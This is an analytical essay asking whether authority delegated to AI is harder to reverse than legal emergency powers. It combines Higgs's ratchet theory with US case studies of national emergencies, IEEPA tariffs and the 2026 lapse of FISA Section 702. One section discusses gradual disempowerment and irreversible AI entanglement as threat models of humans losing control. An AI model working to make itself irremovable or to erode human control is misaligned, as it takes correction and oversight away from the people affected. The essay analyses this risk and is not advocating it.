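# Is authority given to AI harder to take back than legal emergency powers?

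## What the ratchet claim says and how it can be tested

Emergency powers are legal authorities that a government may use in a crisis but not, or not so freely, in ordinary times. Governments have used them to close banks, fix prices, seize factories and hold people without trial. Governments usually promise that the powers are temporary, and lawyers, historians and economists have argued for decades about how much that promise is worth. Sceptics compare emergency powers to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns only one way. A contributor to Crooked Timber (2010), an academic group blog, explained that a ratchet is stable in each position, that a moderate push moves it forward, and that nothing moves it back short of breaking the mechanism. In politics the word is used more loosely, for a pattern in which a power or practice expands in a crisis and afterwards stays above the level it would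 otherwise have had.

Some researchers now make a similar claim about artificial intelligence. Delegation to AI means letting an automated system take decisions or actions that people took before, whether or not any rule provides for it. Firms and public bodies let such systems answer customers, trade shares, write software and decide which posts stay online. Rollback means taking a delegated task or power back, in whole or in part. A legislature grants an emergency power often in alarm and often with an end date, whereas a firm hands work to software because it is cheaper or faster, or because a competitor has already done so, and sets no end date. But no law protects the firm's arrangement, and the firm may drop it at any time, so it is unclear which of the two is easier to reverse.

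### Higgs's five stages

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the ratchet claim its standard form in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of how the United States government grew in the twentieth century. The main crises he studies are the two world wars and the Great Depression. He divides each episode into five stages: normal growth, sudden expansion, a plateau, retrenchment, and normal growth again. Retrenchment leaves the government larger than it would have been if its earlier growth had continued, and growth then resumes at about its earlier rate.

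Write G(t) for the actual size of government at time t, and G*(t) for the size it would have had without the crisis. Higgs's claim then has four parts:

1. G rises suddenly and by a lot when the crisis begins.
2. G falls substantially when the crisis ends.
3. When the fall stops, G is still larger than G*.
4. G stays larger than G* indefinitely, presumably until the next crisis.

Popular versions tend to leave out the second part and claim that emergency powers never shrink. In Higgs's account, government shrinks considerably after each war, but not all the way. The fourth part is the hardest to satisfy, because if G slowly drifts back to G*, the episode was a long interruption and not a ratchet.

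Higgs cared more about what officials could order people to do than about how many officials there were. A government grows when it hires soldiers at the going wage to fight a war, but it gains a new kind of authority when it conscripts them. Budgets and payrolls don't capture most of that difference. Totals can also mislead when the population is growing. Hall and Yonk (2025), in *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect*, the introduction to a journal symposium on Higgs, report that federal employment rose from 1.9 million in January 1950 to 3 million in June 2024. The American population more than doubled in those years, so the federal workforce shrank relative to it. The Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, grew from about 9,500 pages to 90,402 by the end of 2023. That is closer to what Higgs had in mind, though page count is a crude measure of authority.

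The usual explanation in the 1980s for why the retreat stops early was that agencies and their clients lobby to survive. Higgs accepted this but thought it incomplete, because it cannot explain why judges read the Constitution differently after a crisis, or why voters who gain nothing from an agency tolerate it. He argued that beliefs also change. People who live under emergency controls find that the disasters conservatives predicted did not happen. Officials get better at running the controls and some people build careers on them, while almost nobody learns how to make the older arrangement work better.

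One of his examples shows how a power can outlast the emergency that prompted it. In 1917 Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act, which let the president regulate or prohibit dealings in gold and foreign exchange, and Woodrow Wilson used it to restrict gold exports during the war. The act stayed in force after the wartime restrictions ended, and in 1933, in peacetime, Franklin Roosevelt used it to close the country's banks, the first in a series of steps that took the United States off the gold standard. The residue of a power or practice is what remains after it has officially ended. In *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, Higgs (2009) lists its typical forms: agencies that keep operating, laws that stay in force, court decisions that bind later courts and, above all, a public whose political instincts have changed.

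### The demand for a mechanism

Two American law professors, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, criticized this reasoning in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), which discusses how far courts should defer to the executive after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Civil libertarians wanted judges to apply the same constitutional rules in an emergency as at any other time. Their two main reasons were the ratchet and the tendency of frightened people to make bad policy. Posner and Vermeule replied that nobody had identified a mechanism that lets executive power rise and then prevents it from falling, or explained why the voters and legislators who granted a power wouldn't withdraw it if they could. They also argued that people who expected a power to be permanent would presumably be slower to grant it, so the theory implausibly assumes that the public never learns from earlier crises.

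Posner and Vermeule also argued that, although executive power did grow over the twentieth century, long-run changes in technology and population explain that growth better than a series of emergencies does. Individual rights grew over the same period, which is hard to explain if power moves only one way. In *Emergencies and Political Change* (Posner and Vermeule, 2004), part of a later exchange, they went further and argued that crises often improve things. They credit the Civil War with emancipation and the Depression with social security and labour regulation, and they note that the vote has often widened during or after wars because soldiers could claim it.

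That second argument is weaker against Higgs than it looks. Social security, labour law and the administrative state also support his claim, because they stayed after the crisis ended. These examples show that residue can be good, which matters when deciding whether to fear ratchets, but they don't show that it is rare.

Vermeule (2008), in *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7*, studied the making of three anti-terrorism statutes and found that the executive got much less than it asked for each time. After September 11 the White House wanted authority to use force against any future terrorism or aggression, but Congress confined it to those responsible for the attacks and those who harboured them. The administration asked to detain foreigners indefinitely without judicial review and got seven days, with review. In Britain, Tony Blair's government proposed to hold terrorism suspects for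 ninety days instead of fourteen, and the House of Commons rejected the proposal. These cases are good evidence about how emergency powers begin, but the ratchet claim is about how they end, and a footnote in the same article gives some support for it. House Republicans had insisted that the most contested parts of the Patriot Act, the American surveillance and policing law of October 2001, carry sunset clauses, which end a legal power on a set date unless someone renews it. When the date came, Congress extended the provisions several times, amended them slightly and made most of them permanent. A defender of Vermeule could answer that Congress had four years to consider the powers and decided they were worth keeping. The renewals alone cannot show whether that explanation or the ratchet claim is right.

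American lawyers have since offered a mechanism of the kind Posner and Vermeule asked for. *Delegation Running Ratchet*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, discusses what it calls the retrieval problem, which came up in the Supreme Court argument in the tariff case *Learning Resources*. Congress can hand a power to the president by an ordinary majority, and the president will gladly sign the bill. To get the power back, Congress must pass another bill, which the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Obstacles of this sort, which make a power harder to end than to create, are called formal entrenchment. The mechanism is real, but it depends on a president with a veto, and the essay treats some grants of power as much harder to retrieve than others.

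A firm that uses AI faces no comparable legal barrier to taking back authority. If delegation to AI behaves like a ratchet, something other than law must make it hard to reverse.

### The same claim about machines

The most developed candidate explanation for the ratchet is competition. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their civilisation without any AI system rebelling or seeking power. In their account, AI becomes a cheaper or better alternative to people in almost every function, including labour, decision-making, art and companionship. Organisations that hand work to AI outcompete those that hold back. People and firms then invest less in human skills, so the human alternative to AI gets worse. States have had to care about citizens partly because they needed their work and taxes, and firms have had to care about workers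 for similar reasons. Once machines do the work, that need weakens, and so does people's ability to object. The loss of control eventually becomes effectively irreversible, and Kulveit and colleagues add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this process.

The decay of human skills in this account closely resembles what Higgs observed in countries under wartime controls, which stop learning how to run their markets. Strictly, the process is not a ratchet, because it can happen without a crisis. A crisis could speed it up by pushing organisations to automate in a month what they would otherwise have automated over years, but the steady pressure comes from rivals and would exist in calm times too.

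The argument is also almost entirely theoretical. It concerns systems that outperform people in nearly every area, and it extrapolates from how markets and states have treated people whose labour they needed. Present-day cases can test its early steps (whether those who hold back lose out to rivals, and whether skills decay) but not its last step.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), permanent disempowerment requires that people lose meaningful influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. Dependence on AI or temporary delegation is not enough, since people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the objectives and the rules. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a framework in which people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling the AI systems. A town, for example, can keep control of its traffic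 without anybody at the town hall setting the lights, provided somebody there can change the goals the lights serve.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes its author calls very rough, replies in detail to *Gradual Disempowerment*. The author grants that competition and cultural change could strip most people of power, but doubts that everyone would lose it as long as AI systems do what their owners intend. Income earned by machines would go to the people who own them. The leaders of a few powerful states and a few leading AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and a strong interest in keeping control. Because these leaders are few and deal with each other repeatedly, they could sustain cooperation more easily. The process is also gradual, so people could study problems and respond as they appear, which they could not do in a sudden takeover. The author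 guesses that all people losing power despite AI doing what its owners intend is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that does not do what its owners intend.

In the reply, the author expects some people, but not most, to keep control. Its best argument is that a handful of leaders can coordinate, but this works only at the top. It offers little to a middling insurance company with forty competitors it cannot bargain with. The author also found the strongest version of the opposing case, with about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs of states, more convincing than expected. The two sides disagree less about whether competition pushes decisions towards machines than about how strongly it does so, and whether people who see where it leads can still stop.

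### Harder to undo, or easier?

There is a good argument that authority delegated to AI will be harder to take back than powers granted by any emergency statute, because nobody has to renew it. A national emergency declared by a US president lapses unless the president renews it every year, however casually presidents do this. An AI system keeps working until somebody decides to remove it, and that person then has to explain the lost time and money. Competition makes removal harder still. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) predicts that competitors will cede more and more control to AI "because they cannot afford not to". *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a self-reinforcing dependence, in which operations run by AI set a pace that only more AI can match, followed by an "irreversible entanglement", the point at which nobody can remove AI from essential infrastructure and markets without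 risking their collapse.

The ratchet literature includes a similar argument about rival states. Hall and Yonk summarise a paper by Yonk and Alec Stamm on relations between the United States and China since the 1970s. In that paper, each government's expansion acts as a crisis for the other, which expands in response, so both have less opportunity to shrink than in Higgs's original model. Yonk and Stamm conclude that ratchets between rivals are more persistent and more intense than ratchets within one country. Competing firms are not states, but if the pattern carries over, the retrenchment stage would be weaker for them too.

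However, to end a statutory power, a legislature has to find time, assemble a majority and sometimes survive a veto, while a head of customer service can simply decide to stop using a chatbot. No law makes most AI delegation harder to stop than to start, so Posner and Vermeule's question applies: if the people who delegated authority can also withdraw it, what prevents them? Competition is an answer only where withdrawing would actually hurt them, which can be tested.

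The argument from competition tends to confuse two ways a rollback can go wrong. It can leave whoever makes it worse off, or it can fail to reduce total use because rivals take up what was given up. Either can happen without the other. A tax office that scraps an automated fraud filter must pay for more inspectors, but total use falls because no rival tax office takes over the filter's work. A publisher that drops machine-written articles might win back readers and profit from it, while other sites publish enough extra machine-written articles to make up the difference.

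The distinction between a futile rollback and a damaging one matters because people withdraw AI for different reasons. A manager who drops a system because it makes expensive mistakes does not care whether a competitor picks it up. A government that restricts AI to protect its citizens' influence over their own society cares a great deal. Kulveit and colleagues are worried about futility when they warn that one country's limits work poorly if other countries do not adopt them. Firms would be stopped from trying at all by the losses they expect. The strongest form of the claim is that a firm or state that withdrew alone while its rivals carried on would lose so much that none will attempt it. A single firm that withdrew alone and did well would refute that claim, but not the worry about futility.

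Evidence that AI systems are easy to withdraw today will also go out of date. Dropping a system is easy while people can do the job about as well, but it gets harder as the system improves and the people who used to do the job move on.

### The baseline problem

Suppose a retailer's software handles 20 per cent of customer enquiries, and the share is rising by five percentage points a year. A crisis pushes it to 70 per cent, and two years later it has settled at 45. That is 25 points higher than before the crisis, but the share would have risen by 10 points anyway, so the crisis accounts for only 15. Now suppose the share stays near 45 per cent for some years, then edges up to 55 per cent by year seven, which is where the old trend would have taken it. In that case the crisis only brought automation forward, and the fourth part of Higgs's claim fails.

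This is the baseline problem, and it is worse for AI than for government because AI use is growing fast for reasons unrelated to emergencies. A before-and-after comparison will appear to show a ratchet almost anywhere. It can also hide a rollback. If the retailer went back to exactly 20 per cent two years after the crisis, it would seem to have returned to normal, but it would be ten points below its pre-crisis trend.

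Historians of government have never solved the problem. The economist Tyler Cowen offered Sweden as a counterexample to Higgs because it stayed out of both world wars and still got a large state, so perhaps war is not what makes states large. In the comments on Econlib (2014), an economics website, one reader answered that the Swedish data show a country that went through both crises without fighting, with a change of trend in the 1930s and only partial retrenchment after 1945. Another pointed out that some key steps towards bigger government, such as the American income tax amendment, came just before the First World War. These blog comments settle nothing about Sweden, but they show how hard it is to find a country that escaped the crisis and can stand in for G*.

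The obvious alternative is to extend the pre-crisis trend line, but this can underestimate or overestimate the residue. Higgs suggested that without crises to break down resistance, the ordinary growth of government might have stalled, in which case a straight extrapolation makes the residue look too small. With AI, the opposite error is more likely. If the systems improve quickly, their use would have grown faster anyway, and extrapolating from the slower years before a crisis wrongly attributes the extra growth to the crisis.

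### Five questions for any case

A surveillance statute and a customer-service chatbot have little in common, so any comparison has to put the same questions to both.

1. Does the authority lapse unless somebody renews it? A sunset clause puts the work on those who want to keep a power. Without one, the work falls on those who want to end it. The Patriot Act is a reminder that an end date on paper and an actual ending are different things.

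2. Who can end it? It may be a single manager, a regulator, a court, or a legislature that must first get past a veto. The fewer people who have to agree, the weaker the formal entrenchment.

3. What does ending it cost them? Part of the answer is the switching cost, the one-time expense of changing back, such as recruiting and training a team again. Another part is any running disadvantage against rivals who carry on, which lasts as long as they do. A firm can plan for the first. The second is the one on which the argument from competition depends. Whether the rollback was futile is a separate matter, and one has to look at the rivals to find out.

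4. How long did it last? The length of the crisis is the natural yardstick. For a power or system still in use, the answer can only be "so far", and a collection of cases that have all ended will make authority look more reversible than it is.

5. What residue stayed? For governments Higgs's list is a fair start: agencies, statutes, precedents, habits of mind. For AI one would look for staff who never came back, skills that nobody practises any more, and managers who now reach for the software first when the next crisis comes. In both cases the measure is the gap between what remained and what would have been there anyway.

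## Presidential emergencies in the United States since 1976

Harry Truman declared a national emergency in December 1950, during the Korean War. It was still in force in the early 1970s, and by then presidents had used it to fight in Vietnam without going back to Congress for the powers. In 1973 the Senate set up a committee to look for other emergencies that had never been ended. The committee found four still in force, the oldest of which Franklin Roosevelt had declared over the banking crisis in 1933 (Little, 2025, *What Is a National Emergency, and How Often Do Presidents Declare Them?*).

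Nobody had a list of the powers these emergencies kept alive. According to *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* (2025), an article in the newsletter The Preamble, the only searchable copy of federal law was at an Air Force facility in Colorado. The committee had it searched for words such as "emergency" and "invasion", and found more than 470 powers. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended the four old emergencies and gave every new one an expiry date. Congress wrote the Act to stop temporary powers from becoming permanent, so it is a fair test of whether an expiry date can do that.

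### How the Act works

The president starts an emergency by signing an order or proclamation that names the powers he means to use, and publishing it in the Federal Register. The Act sets no definition of an emergency that he must meet. Goitein (2024), a lawyer who studies emergency powers at the Brennan Center for Justice, explains in her testimony to a Senate committee, *Statement of Elizabeth Goitein*, that the drafters removed a definition from an early draft because they thought it too broad. They left the matter to the individual laws that confer the powers, but most of those laws do not define an emergency either.

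An emergency declaration only gives the president access to powers in other laws, more than 130 of them by Goitein's count and at least 150 by Little's. They include calling up reservists, moving money into military construction and banning farm exports. Diamond (2026) points out in *One Emergency After Another* that nearly 100 of these powers require nothing beyond the declaration. A president who declares an emergency over one problem may therefore use powers that have little to do with it. Presidents have mostly held back, and Goitein reports that they have never invoked nearly 70 per cent of the powers.

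The emergency power presidents use most comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. It lets the president freeze property and block transactions to meet an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Congress passed it because presidents had been regulating the economy in peacetime under the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Roosevelt had used to close the banks.

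An emergency ends on its anniversary unless, in the ninety days before, the president publishes a notice that it will continue and sends the notice to Congress. The statute does not require the notice to give reasons. Diamond notes that Donald Trump extended his national energy emergency in January 2026 without adding any explanation.

The president can also end an emergency at any time, and in theory Congress can too. Each house must meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it. Under the 1976 version of the law, a simple majority in both houses could end an emergency without the president's approval. Ending an emergency does not undo what officials did under it. Pending cases continue, and penalties already incurred still stand.

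### What the Chadha decision changed

In 1983 the Supreme Court decided *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case in which the House of Representatives alone had overruled an official's decision to let a man stay in the country. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal position only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. The ruling also made the 1976 Act's method for Congress to end emergencies unconstitutional. Congress amended the Act in 1985 (Justia, *2019 US Code*, 2019), and to end an emergency it must now pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto like any other bill.

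If all hundred senators vote, 34 of them can therefore keep an emergency in force against the wishes of everyone else in Congress. This is a very pure example of the retrieval problem from the tariff litigation, and nobody planned it. Congress had granted the powers along with an easy way to take them back, and the Court struck down that method but left the powers in place.

The veto does not fully explain why emergencies persisted, because Congress rarely tried to end them. Goitein calculates that it should have met more than ninety times to review emergencies. Before 2019 its members had introduced just one resolution to end one, and the president revoked that emergency before they could vote. The record fits two explanations. Congress may have seen no point in passing resolutions it expected the president to veto, or it may have been content with the emergencies, since most served to impose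 sanctions on unpopular foreign governments.

Congress first seriously tried to end a presidential emergency in 2019. Trump had asked Congress for money to build a wall on the Mexican border, and Congress had refused, so he declared an emergency and took the money from military construction. Both houses voted to end the emergency, with twelve Republican senators joining the Democrats. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override him. Six months later both houses voted to end it again, Trump vetoed that resolution too, and the Senate failed to override him. Posner and Vermeule had asked why legislators who regret granting a power wouldn't simply withdraw it. In 2019 majorities in both houses tried twice, but they lacked the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

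Joe Biden ended the border emergency on his first day in office in January 2021, and Trump declared a new one on his first day back, four years later.

### How the Covid-19 emergency ended

Congress has ended a presidential emergency by resolution once. Trump declared the Covid-19 emergency on 13 March 2020. Both houses voted to end it in early 2023, and Biden signed the resolution on 10 April. He had already promised to end the emergency in May, so the resolution ended it about a month early. Goitein thinks the House probably could not have overridden a veto.

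The COVID-19 emergency lasted three years, which is short for these emergencies, but its purpose still changed in that time. Trump and then Biden used the declaration to pause student loan payments, a plausible response to a sudden loss of income. In August 2022 Biden relied on it for a plan to cancel up to $20,000 of debt per borrower, although student debt had been a problem for years before the virus. The Supreme Court struck the plan down. Presidents have also extended emergency powers over the military to new purposes. George W. Bush used the emergency he declared after the attacks of September 11, 2001 to keep soldiers in service for the Iraq War, and in 2017 Trump used it to deal with a shortage of Air Force pilots.

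### What became of the 91 declarations

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations as of 24 June 2026. Jimmy Carter issued the oldest in November 1979, ten days after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, and every president since Carter has renewed the emergency.

The number of national emergencies in force has risen. The Congressional Research Service counted 30 in February 2019 (Aftergood, 2019, *National Emergencies, and More from CRS*), Goitein counted 43 in May 2024, and The Preamble counted 48 in August 2025. The June 2026 list includes 47 that presidents had declared or renewed in the previous twelve months and another ten with no recorded ending and no recent renewal, so the published figure of 48 is about right.

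More than half of all declarations are therefore still in effect, but that proportion overstates how long they last, because many are too recent to have had much chance to end. The 29 that presidents declared from 1979 to 2000 are more informative, since all are now at least 26 years old. The Brennan Center does not publish a survival rate for them, so the tally below is original and based on the status the list gives for each entry.

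| Fate by June 2026 | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Still renewed each year | 6 | Iran (1979), weapons proliferation (1994), Iranian oil (1995), drug traffickers (1995), Cuba (1996), Sudan (1997) |
| Apparently never ended or renewed | 1 | A second declaration on Iran (April 1980) |
| Ended, with a direct successor | 5 | Chemical and biological weapons (1990), which the 1994 weapons emergency replaced |
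| Ended, without a direct successor | 17 | South Africa (1985–1991), Panama (1988–1990), Haiti (1991–1994) |

Of the 29 emergencies, 22 have ended, 12 of them after less than five years. Presidents ended the emergencies concerning South Africa, Panama and Haiti after circumstances changed.

Five is a cautious count of the successors, however. George W. Bush ended three emergencies over the former Yugoslavia with a single order in 2003, but the same order modified a newer one on the Western Balkans, which Trump renewed in June 2026. Barack Obama ended the Burma emergency in 2016, and Biden declared another in 2021. The longest chain of successive emergencies concerns export controls. The statute behind the controls lapsed repeatedly, and presidents kept the rules in force by declaring emergencies under IEEPA in 1983, 1984, 1990, 1994 (twice) and 2001. The 2001 emergency was still in force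 on the June 2026 list.

Emergencies also seem to last longer than they used to. Of the 29 declared before 2001, nine lasted eighteen years or more. George W. Bush declared fourteen, the last in June 2008, and nine of those were still in force in June 2026. The numbers are small, but they suggest that presidents are not getting better at ending old emergencies.

Goitein found that 72 of the 79 declarations up to May 2024 served solely or mainly to impose sanctions. Officials intend many of these to be semi-permanent, and the emergency is largely a formality. After Obama declared in 2015 that the situation in Venezuela was an extraordinary threat to national security, one of his advisers had to explain that the government did not really believe this. Declarations outside IEEPA have been more like real emergencies. The one after Hurricane Katrina lasted eight weeks, and the 2009 swine flu declaration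 was never renewed. Goitein concluded in 2024 that presidents had shown considerable restraint with these other powers. Diamond, who works for an environmental law group critical of Trump's energy policy, argues that this restraint has gone. By his count, Trump issued roughly as many emergency orders outside IEEPA in the first year of his second term as any of his predecessors did in a whole presidency. Diamond's method, searching orders for the word "emergency", is crude, but the difference is large.

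### The emergency tariffs

In 2025 Trump became the first president to use IEEPA to impose tariffs. He declared emergencies over drugs coming from Canada, Mexico and China and over the trade deficit, and imposed the tariffs in response. According to the American Society of International Law, the rates were up to 25 per cent on Canadian and Mexican goods, up to 145 per cent on some Chinese goods, and a baseline of 10 per cent on goods from every trading partner.

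On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs (Hickey 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). Trump signed the order *Ending Certain Tariff Actions* (2026) the same day, and customs officers stopped collecting the duties on 24 February. The government had collected more than $130 billion by then, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. It imposed replacement tariffs under a different trade law within hours of the ruling.

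Under the order, the emergencies themselves were to "remain in effect", as the accounting firm EY (2026) pointed out to its clients. On 24 March, nine days before the trade emergency's first anniversary, Trump renewed it for another year. The Brennan Center's list has no renewal notice for the three drug emergencies, whose anniversary fell on 1 February, but the list may be missing one.

A court can thus quickly block a particular use of emergency power, which Congress could not do in 2019, but the emergency itself stays in force. Elena Chachko, a law professor at Berkeley, told WBHM in *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate* that a president who overextends a useful instrument invites limits on it. This checks new uses but does little about the dozens of sanctions emergencies that presidents use routinely, because IEEPA clearly allows sanctions.

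### Why the expiry date does so little

How hard it is to renew a power under a sunset clause depends on who must approve the renewal. Under the National Emergencies Act, the president alone decides, and can extend an emergency for another year by publishing a short notice.

Letting an emergency lapse is more trouble than renewing it. If a president did not renew the 1979 emergency, the sanctions based on it would lose their legal basis, and he would have to answer for a concession to Iran he may not have intended. Goitein told Little that the government still renews it because "we still want to do them", meaning the sanctions. So a president will renew an old emergency even if he has no strong view about it, and certainly if he likes having the power.

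The 29 older declarations support this. Presidents ended 21 of the 22 themselves, by order. The other, an emergency over Russian uranium, lapsed on its anniversary in June 2013, but by then Obama had declared a new one to protect the same property. The second Iran declaration of 1980 presumably lapsed too, since nobody renewed it, but the first remained in effect.

Still, the anniversary has some effect. Eight of those 21 orders came on the anniversary itself or in the two weeks before it, when chance alone would produce about one. The approaching date seems to prompt somebody in the White House to ask whether the emergency is still worth having. In two of the eight cases the president replaced the emergency, but in others, such as Panama, he gave up the power. An annual review by the holder of a power can catch emergencies that he no longer wants, but not those that he wants and shouldn't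 have. The same would be true of a company that has its AI systems reviewed every year by the department that depends on them.

Even when an emergency does lapse, a president can easily declare it again. Trump declared an emergency over foreign equipment in the electricity grid in May 2020. Biden suspended the order for ninety days in January 2021, and nobody appears to have renewed the emergency, so under the Act it should have run out that May. On 26 August 2026, without needing anyone's consent, Trump signed the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), on the same subject.

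Several bills would change who renews emergencies. One of them, the ARTICLE ONE Act, would end every new emergency after thirty days unless Congress voted to continue it. Congress already has to renew some other powers, including surveillance powers. A House committee approved the ARTICLE ONE Act unanimously in 2024, and it reached the House floor that December, a month before Trump took office, but the House never voted on it. Diamond thinks Trump would almost certainly veto such a bill if Congress passed one now.

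## The surveillance law that expired in June 2026

Congress has to vote to renew Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), under which American intelligence agencies make phone, email and cloud companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, without a warrant for each person. In 2008 Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date, and it renewed the law several times. It let the law expire on 12 June 2026, but the agencies went on collecting communications.

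### From secret programme to renewable law

Congress passed FISA in 1978, after a Senate committee found that the government had spied on people in the United States because of their political views. Before wiretapping a target for foreign intelligence, officials had to show a special court probable cause to believe the target was a foreign power or its agent. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration thought this requirement too burdensome. Relying on its own legal theories, it began collecting communications with one end abroad without asking the court.

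The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes what happened to the programme next. The public learned of it in 2005, and the administration then asked the court for approval. In January 2007 the court agreed, and let the government judge whether someone in a conversation had links to al-Qaeda. When the order came up for renewal in May, the court decided to judge each target itself. The administration complained of an "intelligence gap" and went to Congress.

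Congress responded in August 2007 with the Protect America Act, which was meant to last 180 days. It let the attorney general authorize collection for up to a year at a time against people reasonably believed to be abroad. The court could reject the government's procedures for identifying such people only if it found the government's judgment clearly erroneous. That law expired in February 2008, and in July Congress passed the statute that contains Section 702. Under Section 702, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit a certification, a document setting out how agencies will choose targets, handle Americans' information and search what they collect. If the court approves it, collection may run for up to a year. The court reviews the procedures but not the individual targets. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a summary by the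 privacy site anoni.net, reports about 350,000 targets in 2025.

A practice that began in an emergency, without a statute authorizing it, had become ordinary law within seven years. It never became permanent because Congress set a new end date each time it renewed the law.

| Congress acted | New end date | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2007 | February 2008 | First law allowing collection without a court order for each target |
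| July 2008 | End of 2012 | Section 702 created, with yearly court approval |
| December 2012 | End of 2017 | Nothing of substance |
| January 2018 | End of 2023 | Court-reviewed rules for searching the data, limits on FBI searches |
| December 2023 | 19 April 2024 | A short extension inside the annual defence bill |
| April 2024 | 20 April 2026 | Stricter FBI rules, but more companies and subjects covered |
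| Spring 2026, twice | 12 June 2026 | Short extensions while talks continued |

Congress authorized the surveillance for about five years at a time until 2018, then for two years, then for weeks. The shrinking terms suggest that opponents were gaining bargaining power. Most of the dispute concerns Americans. When a foreign target writes to someone in Chicago, that person's messages also enter the database, and the FBI can search for them by name without a warrant. Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a commentary that favours a warrant requirement, cites an April 2022 court opinion that counted more than 278,000 improper searches. The people the FBI had searched for included 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

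The 2024 renewal both tightened and widened the power. It ordered yearly training for FBI staff and penalties for improper searches, and it banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target. It also allowed collection on drug trafficking and widened the duty to assist to cover almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. Goitein (2026) told the Senate in January that the government could now compel help from "a dizzying range of U.S. companies and organizations".

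Reported FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The FBI had already adopted some of the approval rules that Congress wrote into law in 2024, so the drop cannot all be due to the renewal. Still, the approaching expiry date gave the bureau a good reason to reform. Goitein also warned that the FBI does not record every search, so the real number may be much higher.

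Whether this counts as a ratchet depends on the baseline. The government has more authority than it had in 2000, but Congress might well have rewritten the 1978 law without any attack, because much of the world's private correspondence now passes through American companies. Posner and Vermeule's argument that technology explains the growth of executive power better than emergencies do has some force here. The attacks better explain why the programme started in secret and why Congress wrote the first law in a hurry.

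### How the law lapsed

In spring 2026 the House voted down an 18-month extension of the law without changes and a five-year extension with some changes, according to *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*, a law firm's briefing. Congress passed two short extensions instead. On 29 April the House approved a renewal to April 2029 by 235 votes to 191. The bill provided for monthly reviews of FBI searches for Americans' data, approval of those searches by lawyers, and criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the rules, but it did not require a warrant, according to *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* in the newsletter Banner and Backbone.

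Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, as acting director of national intelligence. KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), an NPR report, describes Pulte as known for using his position to attack people the president saw as enemies. Democrats who had long supported Section 702 said they would not renew it while Pulte was Trump's pick. On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the House bill. On 11 June the House rejected a short extension, 218 to 198. Nineteen Republicans voted against it and seven Democrats voted for it, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). The law expired at the end of 12 June.

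In that majority, Republicans such as Thomas Massie wanted a warrant requirement, while most Democrats were protesting against Pulte. Several of those who voted no had called the programme vital, so Congress had not concluded that the country could do without it. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had said that "we couldn't go without 702 for that six months" (quoted in the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse*, 2026).

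### Why collection continued

The surveillance court approved the latest certifications on 17 March 2026 for one year. Under a transition clause in the 2008 statute, any order or directive already in force "shall continue in effect" until its own expiry date. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the court keeps its oversight of those orders and can hold a company in contempt for disobeying one. Companies also keep their legal protection against lawsuits from customers. According to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026), a company that refuses a valid directive faces fines of $250,000 a day or more.

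Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said before the lapse that nobody had tested this theory in court. That is true of Section 702, but the court had ruled on a similar clause in the 2007 law. That law expired in February 2008, five months before Congress replaced it, and Yahoo refused to comply with a directive issued under it. The court held that the directive was still valid and ordered Yahoo to obey. The Brennan Center adds that Congress later strengthened the clause. The Center wants a warrant requirement and was trying to show lawmakers they could safely hold out for one, but the text of the clause and the 2008 ruling support its reading.

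By mid-July the alarm had faded. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that House talks had stalled and legislators had moved on to other bills. Speaker Mike Johnson had earlier warned that about 65 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing depended on the programme. A Republican congressman, Derrick Van Orden, now described the programme as "sort of dark, it's not really dark". Trump had announced he would not approve a renewal unless Congress also passed his election bill.

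In November Jay Clayton, by then director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. Banner and Backbone cites The Intercept's account of the hearing for this. Clayton was asking Congress to restore the law, and a large drop would have helped his case, so his admission is somewhat more credible. He addressed only the number of messages, not whether they were as useful as before. He still urged Congress to act soon because companies might otherwise refuse to comply.

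### The defence bill

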